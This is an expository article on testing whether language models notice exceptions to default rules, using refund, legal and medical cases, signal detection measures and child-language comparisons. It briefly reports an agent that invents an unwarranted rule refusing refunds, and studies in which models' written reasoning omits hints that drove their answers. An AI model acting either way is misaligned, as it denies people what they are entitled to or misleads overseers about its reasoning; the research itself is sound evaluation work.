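# Measuring whether language models notice when an exception overrides the default rule

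## What it means for an exception to override a default

Most rules that people use hold only by default. English forms the past tense with "-ed", but the past tense of "go" is "went". A standard drug is safe for most patients but dangerous for some. A tax office penalises early withdrawals from a pension but waives the penalty for some of them. People now ask large language models about all of these rules. The models learn to predict the next word from vast quantities of text, which contains the common pattern far more often than any single exception. A model may therefore apply the pattern where it does not hold, and its average score can hide the mistake because most test questions are ordinary cases.

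Logicians call such inferences default or defeasible reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion that one may have to withdraw after learning a new fact. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) uses the field's standard example. Someone who knows that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

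Suppose a shop refunds goods returned within 30 days, but not if the customer has opened them, unless they are faulty. The 30-day refund is the default rule, which holds unless something about the case overrides it. The bar on opened goods is an exception, a condition under which the default gives way to a different answer. The trigger is the fact in a particular case that makes the exception apply, here a broken seal. The clause about faulty goods is an exception to that exception, so the policy forms an exception chain. A near miss is a case that resembles an exception case without meeting the exception's conditions.

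Five customers come back within the 30 days:

| What the customer returns | Correct answer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed kettle | Refund | The default rule |
| An opened kettle in working order | No refund | The exception for opened goods |
| A kettle in a cut-open delivery carton, its own seal intact | Refund | Near miss: the default holds |
| An opened kettle that does not heat | Refund | The exception for faulty goods |
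| An opened kettle that works but makes more noise than the old one | No refund | Near miss: ordinary noise is no fault |

Real policies look much like this. According to the British consumer guide *I want to return my goods, what are my rights?*, published by Which?, most shops set a time limit for returning non-faulty goods, usually 28 days, and many refuse discs and software once the buyer has broken the seal. The British government's guidance to traders, *Accepting returns and giving refunds*, requires a full refund for faulty goods, but the shop owes nothing if the customer knew of the fault when buying.

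### Know, see, apply, stop

To answer correctly when an exception overrides a default, a model has to know the exception, recognize that the case triggers it, change its answer accordingly, and avoid applying the exception beyond its scope. These terms don't imply that the model has a mind, and a model knows an exception here if it states it correctly when asked directly.

The last customer in the table says she bought the kettle ten days ago, has made tea with it twice, and finds it noisier than the old one. The shop owes her nothing. A model that offers her a refund may have failed at only one of four steps. It may not know that the shop bars refunds on opened goods. It may know this but not see that the bar applies, since she never wrote "opened" and the model has to infer it from the tea. It may see that the bar applies, and even write in its reply that the policy excludes opened goods,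 but grant the refund anyway. Or it may handle the bar correctly but then stretch the clause on faulty goods to cover ordinary noise. The shop's records would show the same wrong refund in each case.

The right fix depends on why the model failed to apply the exception. Adding the missing clause to the prompt, the text a user gives the model, helps if the model lacked that information, but not if it quotes the clause and then doesn't follow it.

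Researchers use extra questions to separate knowing a fact from applying it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked which of the two it described. They also tested the decisive fact alone, with a short question about each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low thinking setting, answered both short questions correctly for 76% of the items but still picked the wrong scientist in 19% of those. Of its errors, 61% came on items where it knew both facts, 38% where it knew only one, and about 1% where it knew neither, so partial ignorance could explain a good share of them. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles into the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

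Supplying the relevant knowledge is not always enough. The Korean-language benchmark *KLEAR* (2026) contains questions that need the same knowledge but require more application of it at each level. At the middle level, seven of eight models answered between 83% and 100% of questions correctly when given the knowledge. At the highest level, accuracy with the same help was between 63% and 94%, and adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised every model's accuracy by a further 3 to 15 points.

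A model can also detect an exception without applying it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, using clinical cases written by physicians. The classifier reached an AUROC of 98.2%, meaning that it would score a random hazardous case above a random benign one about 98 times in 100. The model's own written answers flagged 45.1% of the hazards. The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 points, but this calculation is unsound because the two numbers measure different things. A classifier can also pick up information that a model carries but never uses. Even so, the model's internal state often distinguished a hazard that its answer did not flag.

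The cause of a wrong answer can be unclear even when the model's reasoning is visible. One failure case in *RuleWeaver* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning with large sets of rules, involves a rule that unpaid fees accrue interest unless an exception applies. The case contained only an email promising a future draft, which did not satisfy the exception, yet the model concluded that no interest was due. *RuleWeaver* classifies this as applying an exception with its effect reversed, but the error could equally be described as treating the promised document as if it already existed.

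Correct answers are also ambiguous, because a model can give one without noticing the exception. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that spread online in February 2026, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. But a model that recommends driving on every such question also scores as correct, and only a changed question, such as a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card, reveals the error. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on professional rules about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. The models averaged 95.9% on the action they recommended, but the share of answers that cited the relevant professional framework ranged from 25.6% for one model to 76.9% for another. A model can follow a rule without citing it, so the low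 figures don't prove that models chose the right action by luck, but they leave that possibility open.

### Missed and false exceptions

A missed exception means applying the default where an exception holds, as when the shop refunds a used kettle in working order. A false exception means departing from the default where no exception holds, as when the shop turns away the customer who cut open only the delivery carton. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call these errors under-triggering and over-triggering; Li and colleagues call them under-activation and over-activation.

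In one set of cases from Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, a solicitor may act without instructions when the client cannot be reached. The exception clearly applies when the client is unconscious in hospital, a filing is due today, and the right step is uncontroversial. It does not apply in a similar case where the client has ignored two phone calls, nothing is urgent, and nobody has tried email. Across all such cases, the models missed 3.5% of the exceptions that applied and wrongly applied an exception in 1.3% of responses. Those rates come from only 24 exception scenarios, which no practising professional checked.

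When an exception has its own exception, the same error can be labelled in two ways. A shop that refuses to take back an opened kettle with a fault has missed the exception for faulty goods, but one could also say that it applied the exception for opened goods too broadly. Labelling each error by the clause that should have decided the case keeps the terms consistent. Here that is the clause on faulty goods, so the error counts as a missed exception.

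Both errors occur in refund handling. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests AI agents that store memories of earlier cases. In one scenario, an agent remembers a seven-day no-questions return rule and misses an exception by applying the rule to shoes scuffed from outdoor wear. In another, the agent turns a forum post into a rule to refuse certain refund requests from any account with a return rate above 15%. This is a false exception, and it penalizes customers who have done nothing wrong.

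Whether it is worse to miss an exception or to apply one wrongly depends on the domain. A shop that wrongly refunds a used kettle loses its price, but refusing to refund a faulty one harms the customer, and in Britain it is illegal to mislead customers about their rights. In medicine, missing an exception can lead to a dangerous prescription, while wrongly applying one leaves a patient without a drug that would have helped. Where an exception exempts people from a legal requirement, missing it denies them something they are entitled to. Medical confidentiality has an exception when someone faces a foreseeable risk of serious harm. Missing it may leave a victim unwarned, and wrongly applying it irreversibly reveals a patient's secret. Models seem prone to wrongly applying exceptions when a case sounds grave. In medical cases where the risk never reached the threshold for disclosure, ten of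 the twelve models that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested did worse in the high-stakes version, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%.

Reducing one kind of error in a model can increase the opposite kind. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an invented law on spacecraft certification with nested exemptions and 68 cases to decide. It wrongly rejected 7 applicants and wrongly accepted none. A stronger prompt told the model to check each exemption independently. Wrongful rejections fell to 4, but wrongful acceptances rose to 20, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that builds a rule engine to decide such cases in place of a model. They report that by April 2026 the same model, under the same name, got 98.5% of the cases right with the original prompt. The earlier scores are therefore out of date,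 but any fix that changes how readily a model grants exceptions risks the same trade-off.

### Where exceptions come from

An exception may appear in the prompt, come from what the model learned in training, or be something people expect even though it is written nowhere.

When the prompt states the exception, a wrong answer is unlikely to come from not knowing it. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a written safety policy and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, and asks which rules the conversation breaks. Some of the policy's rules waive another rule in stated circumstances. Others share the conversation's topic but do not apply to it, which tests whether the model refrains from applying them.

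With recalled exceptions, the prompt describes only the case. For example, a question may give a drug and a patient's kidney function without the drug label, so the model has to recall the warning. The model then has to carry out all four steps, and testers need separate questions about the facts, like those of Hu and colleagues, to distinguish ignorance from misapplication.

Unwritten exceptions are the hardest to pin down. Holton's *The Exception Proves the Rule* discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's claim that nobody can state all the exceptions to a legal rule. Suppose a shop assistant asks a customer to open the kettle's box at the till to check the colour. The policy has no clause for this, yet most people would expect the shop to take the kettle back. *PolicyBank* (2026) has a similar case. Its written shop policy allows exchanges only for a different product option, but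 a customer wants to exchange a defective office chair for an identical one, and the test counts the agent as right if it agrees. An agent that refuses is following the policy to the letter, so calling its answer an error requires a judgement about what the policy is for. The car wash example also involves an unwritten exception, since no rulebook states that the car must come along. Because no text settles such cases, test builders rely on human judgement. Li and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least four of five raters chose the same action.

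### The frequency hypothesis

The usual explanation for missed exceptions is based on how often a model sees each pattern in training. In *BrainBench* (2026), a collection of brainteasers, the hardest categories were those where the answer that fits most similar-sounding situations is wrong for the one described. For example, walking is nearly always sensible when a destination is close, and *BrainBench* suggests that models have learned this from millions of examples and fall back on it.

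Partial pooling may explain why models miss rare exceptions. In partial pooling, a learner with few observations of a situation improves its estimate by borrowing from similar situations. The textbook estimate is a weighted average of the results observed in the situation and those observed in its group. The situation's own weight is *n* / (*n* + *k*), where *n* is the number of observations and *k* is large when members of the group tend to behave alike. With *k* = 4, a situation seen twice gets a third of the weight, and one seen 200 times gets 98%. Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, tested for this behavior by training GPT-2, a small early language model, on an artificial language. After one pass through the data, the model treated all contexts in a group alike, and by the twentieth it distinguished them. It relied on the group more for rare contexts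 than for frequent ones, but this difference faded by about the fortieth pass. Such borrowing could make a model apply the default where a rare exception holds, though the fading suggests that this lasts only until the model has seen the exception often enough.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, tested the effect of frequency by training models from scratch on synthetic statements. They used two sets of statements that shared some wording but differed in a distinguishing phrase and in the answer, with one set 2 to 100 times as common as the other. The rate at which models gave the common answer to the rarer question rose with the logarithm of that ratio, so going from 2:1 to 20:1 raises the rate as much as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The rate also rose as the distinguishing phrase became shorter relative to the shared wording. Many triggers are similarly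 short, taking up a word or two in a long account of a case.

Hu and colleagues derive a similar result theoretically. In their model of inference, a language model follows a shortcut when the shortcut's link between cue and answer was sufficiently more frequent in training than the correct link. However, their proof assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They acknowledge that a model trained on examples containing both cues together may avoid the error.

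Hu and colleagues' data also count against the simplest version of the idea, that models err by choosing the more famous person. The wrong scientist was the more famous of the two in 61% of questions, yet every model setting had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. They infer that the pull toward the wrong answer comes from particular associations, such as between a person and a prize, but they did not measure how often anything occurred in training. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found a correlation of about −0.04, close to zero, between how frequent a medical concept is and how often models invented a code for it. That study counted frequency in its own test data, and inventing a code is a different mistake from applying a default, so it is weak evidence either way.

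The results of Li and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Models that simply drift towards the common pattern should miss exceptions far more often than they invent them. On 100 pairs of everyday scenarios checked by human raters, however, all ten models acted on a constraint that had been removed from the scenario more often than they missed one that applied. They acted on a removed constraint in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for the raters. Perhaps the cautious answer has itself become a common pattern. If frequency still affects these errors, missed exceptions should become more common as an exception grows rarer relative to its default, with the difficulty of the case held constant.

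## Scoring with paired cases

Suppose a test contains 1,000 cases under one rule, and 50 of them are exceptions. A model that always applies the default scores 95%. A second model catches 45 of the 50 exceptions but also wrongly makes an exception in 60 default cases, so it scores 93.5%. Plain accuracy ranks the first model higher, even though it misses every exception.

Scoring exception cases and default cases separately removes this distortion:

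- Missed-exception rate = missed exceptions ÷ exception cases
- False-exception rate = false exceptions ÷ default cases
- Balanced accuracy = 1 − (missed-exception rate + false-exception rate) ÷ 2
- Pair accuracy = pairs with both cases right ÷ all pairs

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on exception cases and its accuracy on default cases. The model that never makes an exception has a missed-exception rate of 100% and a false-exception rate of 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. The second model has rates of 10% and 6.3%, so its balanced accuracy is about 92%.

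Near misses count as default cases, so the false-exception rate depends on what share of the default cases are near misses. If a model makes a false exception in 20% of near misses but only 1% of obvious default cases, its rate is 20% when all the default cases are near misses and 10.5% when half are. Test builders can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the rate for near misses separately.

### What pair accuracy adds

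Take 100 pairs, each with one exception case and one default case, and a model that gets 70 of the exception cases and 80 of the default cases right. Its pair accuracy cannot exceed 70%, because a pair counts only if the exception case is right. It cannot fall below 50% either, because 30 errors on exception cases and 20 on default cases can spoil at most 50 pairs. In general, if *a* is the accuracy on exception cases, *b* the accuracy on default cases and *w* the share of pairs with both cases wrong, then

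pair accuracy = *a* + *b* − 1 + *w*

and pair accuracy lies between *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *a* and *b*.

On a test with only two possible answers, a model that gets both cases wrong has made an exception where the default holds and applied the default where the exception holds. A model that understands the question should rarely do this, so *w* should be small and pair accuracy should be near its lower limit. Pair accuracy then gives almost the same information as balanced accuracy, on a harsher scale. A model that ignores the trigger and gives both cases the same answer gets 50% on balanced accuracy and 0% on pair accuracy. A high *w* on such a test suggests that the model has misread the rule or that the answer key is wrong.

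With more than two possible answers, a model can easily get both cases wrong without swapping their answers, so pair accuracy becomes a separate measure. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* for questions where the model must pick the exact set of correct options. The best of their 28 models got both cases right in 48.3% of pairs.

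### Sensitivity and criterion

A model with a high missed-exception rate may be bad at telling exception cases from default cases, or it may tell them apart fairly well but make an exception only when the evidence is overwhelming. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each case provides some amount of evidence for an exception, and that the model makes the exception when this amount exceeds a threshold. It also assumes that the amount of evidence follows a bell curve among default cases, and a second bell curve of the same width, centred on a higher value, among exception cases.

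The sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, so a higher *d′* means the model distinguishes the cases better. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the centres. A positive *c* means the model is reluctant to make exceptions, and a negative *c* means it makes them readily.

Both values follow from two shares. *H* is the share of exception cases in which the model makes an exception, which is 1 minus the missed-exception rate. *F* is the share of default cases in which it makes one, which is the false-exception rate. The function *z*(*p*) gives the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.05) is about −1.64. If the default curve has its centre at zero, the threshold must lie at −*z*(*F*). The exception curve has its centre at *d′*, so the same threshold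 must also lie at *d′* − *z*(*H*). Equating the two gives the formula for *d′*, and subtracting the midpoint, *d′*/2, from the threshold gives the formula for *c*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

Here are two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| *F* | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| *z*(*H*) | −0.253 | 0.524 |
| *z*(*F*) | −1.645 | −0.842 |
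| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Criterion *c* | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 75% |
| Possible pair accuracy | 35% to 40% | 50% to 70% |
| Plain accuracy if 5% of cases are exceptions | 92% | 80% |

The two models distinguish exception cases from default cases almost equally well, but model A misses twice as many exceptions as model B because it is far more reluctant to make one. Balanced accuracy and pair accuracy are higher for B, plain accuracy is higher for A, and none of the three shows how similar the models are at telling the cases apart.

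Real models show the same contrast. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which a model must decide whether to call a software tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, two small open models, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. On a sample split evenly between cases that required the tool and cases that did not, Gemma called it 24% of the time. Given its balanced accuracy, this implies an *H* of about 0.39 and an *F* of about 0.09, close to model A.

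Dong and colleagues also built pairs of questions that distinguish models that ignore a trigger from models that are too willing to act. One question asks whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room, and the other asks the same about a dangerously wet room. A model that answers "yes" to both has a pair accuracy of zero. But its probabilities may still favour "yes" more strongly for the dry room, which means that it detects the difference but its threshold for answering "yes" is too low. A model that ignores the state of the room gives the same probabilities for both questions.

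Sensitivity can also be negative, when a model makes exceptions more often in default cases than in exception cases. No shift in the threshold can cause this. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found such inverted judgements when open models had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a German text. A model with negative sensitivity needs different treatment from one that makes exceptions too rarely.

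### Two cautions about the formulas

If a model catches every exception, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the usual remedy, which is to add 0.5 to the number of exceptions caught and 1 to the number of exception cases, and to adjust *F* in the same way. A perfect score then gives a *z*(*H*) of 1.98 on 20 exception cases and 2.58 on 100. Sensitivities near the maximum therefore depend partly on the size of the test, and comparing them across tests of different sizes can mislead.

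The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same width. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested this assumption on language models' confidence in their answers to factual questions and found that it did not hold. If the widths are equal, plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) as the threshold moves gives a straight line with a slope of 1, but the models' slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84.

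This could change the comparison of models A and B. If the slope for model A were 0.6, lowering its threshold until *F* reached 0.20 would raise *H* only to about 0.59, well below B's 0.70. Model B would then be better at telling the cases apart, although the formula gives both nearly the same *d′*. Cacioli's slopes come from a different task, so 0.6 may not apply to exceptions. Still, one measurement each is not enough to show that two models with very different criteria are equally sensitive. Testers can vary the prompt to obtain several pairs of *H* and *F*, or use the model's answer probabilities to trace the whole curve.

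### What a hint changes

A prompt that tells a model to watch for exceptions may only lower its threshold. If model A's criterion fell from 0.95 to 0.16 while its sensitivity stayed the same, it would catch 70% of exceptions instead of 40% and make false exceptions in 20% of default cases instead of 5%, which are model B's rates. Its balanced accuracy would rise by more than seven points, although it would be no better at telling exceptions from default cases. Further hints that only lowered the threshold could add almost nothing, because a sensitivity of 1.4 limits balanced accuracy to about 76%, which the model reaches when its threshold is at the midpoint.

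The best evidence that prompts act this way comes from research on refusals, where the default is to help and the exception is to refuse an unsafe request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer puts before a user's message. Some prompts only named a priority such as safety, others stated when it applied, and the most detailed also included instructions for uncertain cases. The average criterion fell from 0.51 with the vaguest prompts to 0.36 with the most detailed. Average sensitivity rose from 2.36 to 2.41, but the difference was not statistically significant. A model with exactly these averages would go from refusing about 75% of unsafe requests to about 80%, and from refusing 4.6% of safe requests to 5.8%.

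Part of this result is unsurprising, since a prompt that says to refuse when unsure directly asks for a lower threshold. But the criterion was also lower under prompts that stated conditions without any such instruction than under vague prompts. Sensitivity depended slightly on what a prompt emphasized, averaging 2.46 under prompts that encouraged direct answers and 2.25 under prompts that told the model to rely on evidence. The study tested its three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each, and a human checker agreed with the automated labels on just 69% of 105 of their responses. Unlike these prompts, a hint about exceptions could also supply a fact that the model lacks, which could raise sensitivity.

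Dong and colleagues moved the threshold without changing the prompt. They found a direction in a model's internal activations that corresponded to answering "yes" and added it while the model ran. On the tool-calling benchmark, this moved the criterion towards acting in all five models, although the shift was too small or unstable to matter much in two of them. Accuracy changed by at most four points in either direction. When they built the shift into four models by further training, balanced accuracy on other benchmarks rose where a model had started out reluctant and mostly fell where it had started out too willing. Training the same models on correct answers raised sensitivity and increased accuracy on new questions of the same type by 17 to 24 points, but the gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

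A model's criterion on one test may not predict its criterion on another. Dong and colleagues compared 18 models and found almost no correlation between a model's criterion on their own questions and its criterion on three of four outside benchmarks. A model that tends to apply the default rule to tax exemptions may therefore tend to find exceptions in medicine.

The wording of the question can also distort the criterion, because some models prefer one answer word regardless of content. Dong and colleagues reversed some questions, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. In four of 16 models, most of the apparent reluctance was a preference for the word "no". The other 12 stayed reluctant after the correction. A test that asks only "Does the exception apply?" cannot distinguish reluctance from a preference for "no".

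### When exceptions are rare

A test made of pairs contains as many exception cases as default cases, but real cases rarely come in that proportion. Suppose that 2% of real cases are exceptional. Out of 10,000 cases, 200 are exceptions, and model B flags 140 of them. It also flags 20% of the 9,800 default cases, which is 1,960. Only 140 of its 2,100 flags are right, or about 7%. On the paired test, 78% of its flags were right. In general, if a share *p* of cases are exceptional,

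share of flags that are right = *pH* / (*pH* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Model A does better by this measure, with 80 correct flags out of 570, or 14%, but it misses 120 of the 200 exceptions, while B misses 60. Which model is preferable depends on what each error costs. If the formulas' assumptions hold, the criterion with the lowest expected cost is

*c* = ln[((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false exception / cost of a missed exception)] / *d′*

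where ln is the natural logarithm. With exceptions at 2%, a sensitivity of 1.4 and equal costs, the best criterion is about 2.8, and a model with that threshold would catch only about 2% of exceptions. Almost never making an exception is then the right policy. Model A's threshold is the best one if a missed exception costs about 13 times as much as a false one, and model B's if it costs about 40 times as much. In medicine such ratios may be reasonable, while a shop deciding on refunds for used kettles would probably want a model much more reluctant than either.

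Telling a model how rare exceptions are will probably move its threshold, but not by the right amount. By the rules of probability, learning the base rate should change the odds of each judgement by the same factor as it changes the prior odds. Laubrock tested this on the question of who had written a text, using six open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The models adjusted too little before post-training, and most adjusted too much afterwards.

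### Seeing a condition and applying it

Sensitivity does not distinguish a model that overlooked the trigger from one that noticed it but did not act on it. Reading the model's written reasoning is one way to tell. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known mathematics problems and puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and scored only the answers whose reasoning showed that the model had noticed the changed condition.

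Their score, p-pass@*k*, adapts an older one, pass@*k*, which usually means the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. They give the formula for a single attempt. For each answer *i*, let *r*ᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if not, and let *p*ᵢ be 1 if the reasoning registered the condition and 0 if not. Then

p-pass@1 = Σ *r*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ

and the score is 0 if no answer registered the condition. They publish it alongside pass@1, which is plain accuracy, and the p-score, which is the share of answers that registered the condition. Suppose 100 answers divide as follows:

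| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning registered the condition | 32 | 48 |
| Reasoning did not register it | 4 | 16 |

Pass@1 is 36%, the p-score is 80%, and p-pass@1 is 32 out of 80, or 40%. The 48 wrong answers that reflect the condition suggest that the model saw the change and then followed the familiar solution anyway.

A high p-pass@1 can mislead, because each model's score covers a different selection of answers. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give an exact formula for the effect of such a filter, and it applies here as well:

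p-pass@1 − pass@1 = Cov(*r*, *p*) / (share of answers with *p* = 1)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when right answers and registered conditions tend to occur together. In the table it is 0.032, which divided by 0.8 gives the 4-point gap between 36% and 40%. Pan and Pan studied a different filter, which keeps only correctly answered questions when testing whether a model's answer follows from its reasoning. With GLM-5.3 on 1,000 arithmetic problems, this filter raised the result by 7.4 points, and about 43% of that gap reflected differences in the number of steps a problem needed.

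A filter can even reverse the ranking of two models. On the puzzles of Jang and colleagues, o4-mini beat QwQ-32B on p-pass@1 (56% to 39%) but lost on plain accuracy (30% to 38%), because only 40% of its answers passed the filter, compared with 98% of QwQ-32B's. OpenAI does not show users the full reasoning of models such as o4-mini, which may explain why so few of its answers passed. Publishing all four cells of the table for each model would prevent this confusion.

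Jang and colleagues also used a weak test of whether reasoning had registered a condition. They gave a small model, GPT-4o-mini, the question, the correct solution and the first 15 paragraphs of the reasoning, and asked whether any part of the reasoning resembled a step of the solution. A model fails this check if it first takes up the condition in its twentieth paragraph, and it can pass without noticing the condition if it writes down a step that the familiar and altered problems share. Reasoning that resembles the correct solution is also more likely to reach the right answer, so the check itself probably widens the gap between p-pass@1 and pass@1.

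### Whether written reasoning shows what a model noticed

Even if the reasoning is read without error, it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that switches to the hinted answer mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. When the hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier work found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. A model may therefore use a trigger without mentioning it, so a low p-score does not prove that the model overlooked the condition.

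Models may be especially likely to leave a trigger unmentioned when they have to infer it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 open models on prompts that either stated or only implied a user's preferences. In 28 of 30 comparisons, models more often followed a preference without mentioning it when it was only implied. They could usually identify the implied preference when given the material alone. If the same holds for triggers, a customer's remark about making tea could lead a model to refuse a refund without mentioning "opened goods" in its reasoning.

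A model can also make the opposite error and mention a condition that has no influence on its answer. Hou and colleagues tested questions where a drug warning no longer applied, and found that 85.6% of the wrong answers still mentioned the changed fact about the patient. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes research on reasoning that continues long after the model has settled on its answer, so the later text does not affect the decision. It also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be more reliable when the model needs it to solve the task. Written reasoning should therefore be more reliable on a long chain of exceptions than on a question with one obvious trigger, which a model can answer without writing anything down.

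The results also depend on how the reasoning is judged. Young reports that three automated methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had three models judge which answers cited the correct professional framework, one judge put the share at 28.9% and another at 50.6%. The judges ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, so comparisons between models were more reliable than the percentages.

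With open models, researchers can look for the information in the model's internal activations instead of its written reasoning. Laubrock did this with true and false statements, some of them containing a negation. For every model, a simple classifier could identify from the activations, almost without error, whether a statement was true. Several models still answered poorly before post-training, which corrected their answers. Their mistakes therefore did not come from failing to represent the facts, which a score based only on answers could not have shown.

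## Overregularization in children

Children learning English say "goed", "breaked" and "comed", adding the regular ending "-ed" to some of the roughly 180 English verbs that form the past tense in another way. Linguists call this error overregularization. The child misses an exception by applying the default to a word that has its own form. Parents almost never say "breaked", so children cannot simply be copying it and must have worked out the default for themselves. Psychologists have recorded these errors for more than a century and still disagree about their cause.

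### The wug test

A child who says "witches" may know how English forms plurals, or may only have memorized the word. Berko (1958), in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, distinguished the two by testing children on invented words. The experimenter showed the child a drawing of a birdlike animal and called it a wug, then showed two of them and asked the child to finish the sentence "There are two ..." For the past tense, the child saw a man who "knows how to rick" and had to say what he did yesterday. Eighty children aged four to seven took the whole test, and Berko scored their answers against those of 12 adults.

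Most of the children could apply the default to a new word, with 91% saying "wugs" and 73% saying "ricked". But their rules were narrower than adults'. Although 73% could say that ice "melted", only 33% said "motted" for the invented verb "mot", and most of the others repeated the verb unchanged.

Berko also included the invented verbs "bing" and "gling", which resemble irregular verbs such as "sing" and "cling". Half of the adults gave "bang" or "bung" as the past tense of "bing", and three quarters gave "glang" or "glung" for "gling". Only one child in 86 said "bang", and nearly all the others who formed a past tense said "binged". Only 17% of the children gave "rang" for the real verb "ring", and none of the preschoolers did. These children had learned the default rule, but they had not learned enough exceptions to extend an irregular pattern to new words.

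### How often children make the error

*Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), by Gary Marcus and five colleagues, analysed 11,521 irregular past forms in transcripts of the everyday speech of 83 children. The error rate is a share of opportunities:

overregularization rate = overregularized forms ÷ (overregularized forms + correct irregular past forms)

Both "eated" and "ated" count as overregularized. The median overregularization rate was 2.5%, far lower than it would be if children went through a stage of saying "goed" all the time, as many people imagine.

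An earlier version of the study, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, covers 69 children and 11,514 forms and gives the counts for each child. Four children whom researchers recorded over long periods differ widely:

| Child | Correct forms | Errors | Rate | Rate in worst month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2,774 | 49 | 2% | 6% |
| Sarah | 1,993 | 64 | 3% | 12% |
| Eve | 302 | 24 | 7% | 21% |
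| Abe | 1,676 | 511 | 23% | 50% |

Abe, the son of a psychologist who studied these errors, produced 64% of the errors in the data. Excluding him lowers the pooled rate from 7% to 3.1%.

The errors were also rare in a much larger count. In *Errors of multiple exponence in child English*, Hein, Driemel and colleagues (2024) searched public transcripts for the past forms of 37 common irregular verbs and found 100,674 correct forms, 1,771 like "eated" and 382 like "ated". The formula above gives an error rate of 2.1%. This figure is probably low because the verbs include "be", "have" and "do", which children hear constantly, and because the recordings run to age 15, long after most errors have stopped.

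Experiments produce much higher rates. In one that Marcus and colleagues review, children completed sentences with the past tense of real irregular verbs, and overregularized 29% of the time at ages three to four, 49% at five to six and 1% at seven to eight. The prompt may be partly responsible, because a sentence such as "This is a girl who knows how to swing" contains the stem to which the child adds "-ed". To check this, Marcus and colleagues took 91 cases in which Abe used both the right and the wrong form of a verb in one recording. An adult had said the stem beforehand for 10.4% of his errors and 4.4% of his correct forms. The difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test, but it suggests that the wording of a question can lead a child to apply the default rule.

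Asking children to judge a puppet's sentences raises a different problem because, as Marcus and colleagues point out, a child may find it rude to keep correcting the puppet. In one experiment, the youngest children accepted overregularized forms up to 89% of the time. In signal detection terms, accepting errors out of politeness reflects a lenient criterion and doesn't measure sensitivity, the ability to tell correct forms from overregularized ones. The children still preferred the correct forms in 14 of 15 comparisons.

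### U-shaped development

Some abilities get worse before they improve, so accuracy plotted against age forms a U. Irregular verbs are the textbook example. A child first says "came", later sometimes says "comed", and finally returns to "came".

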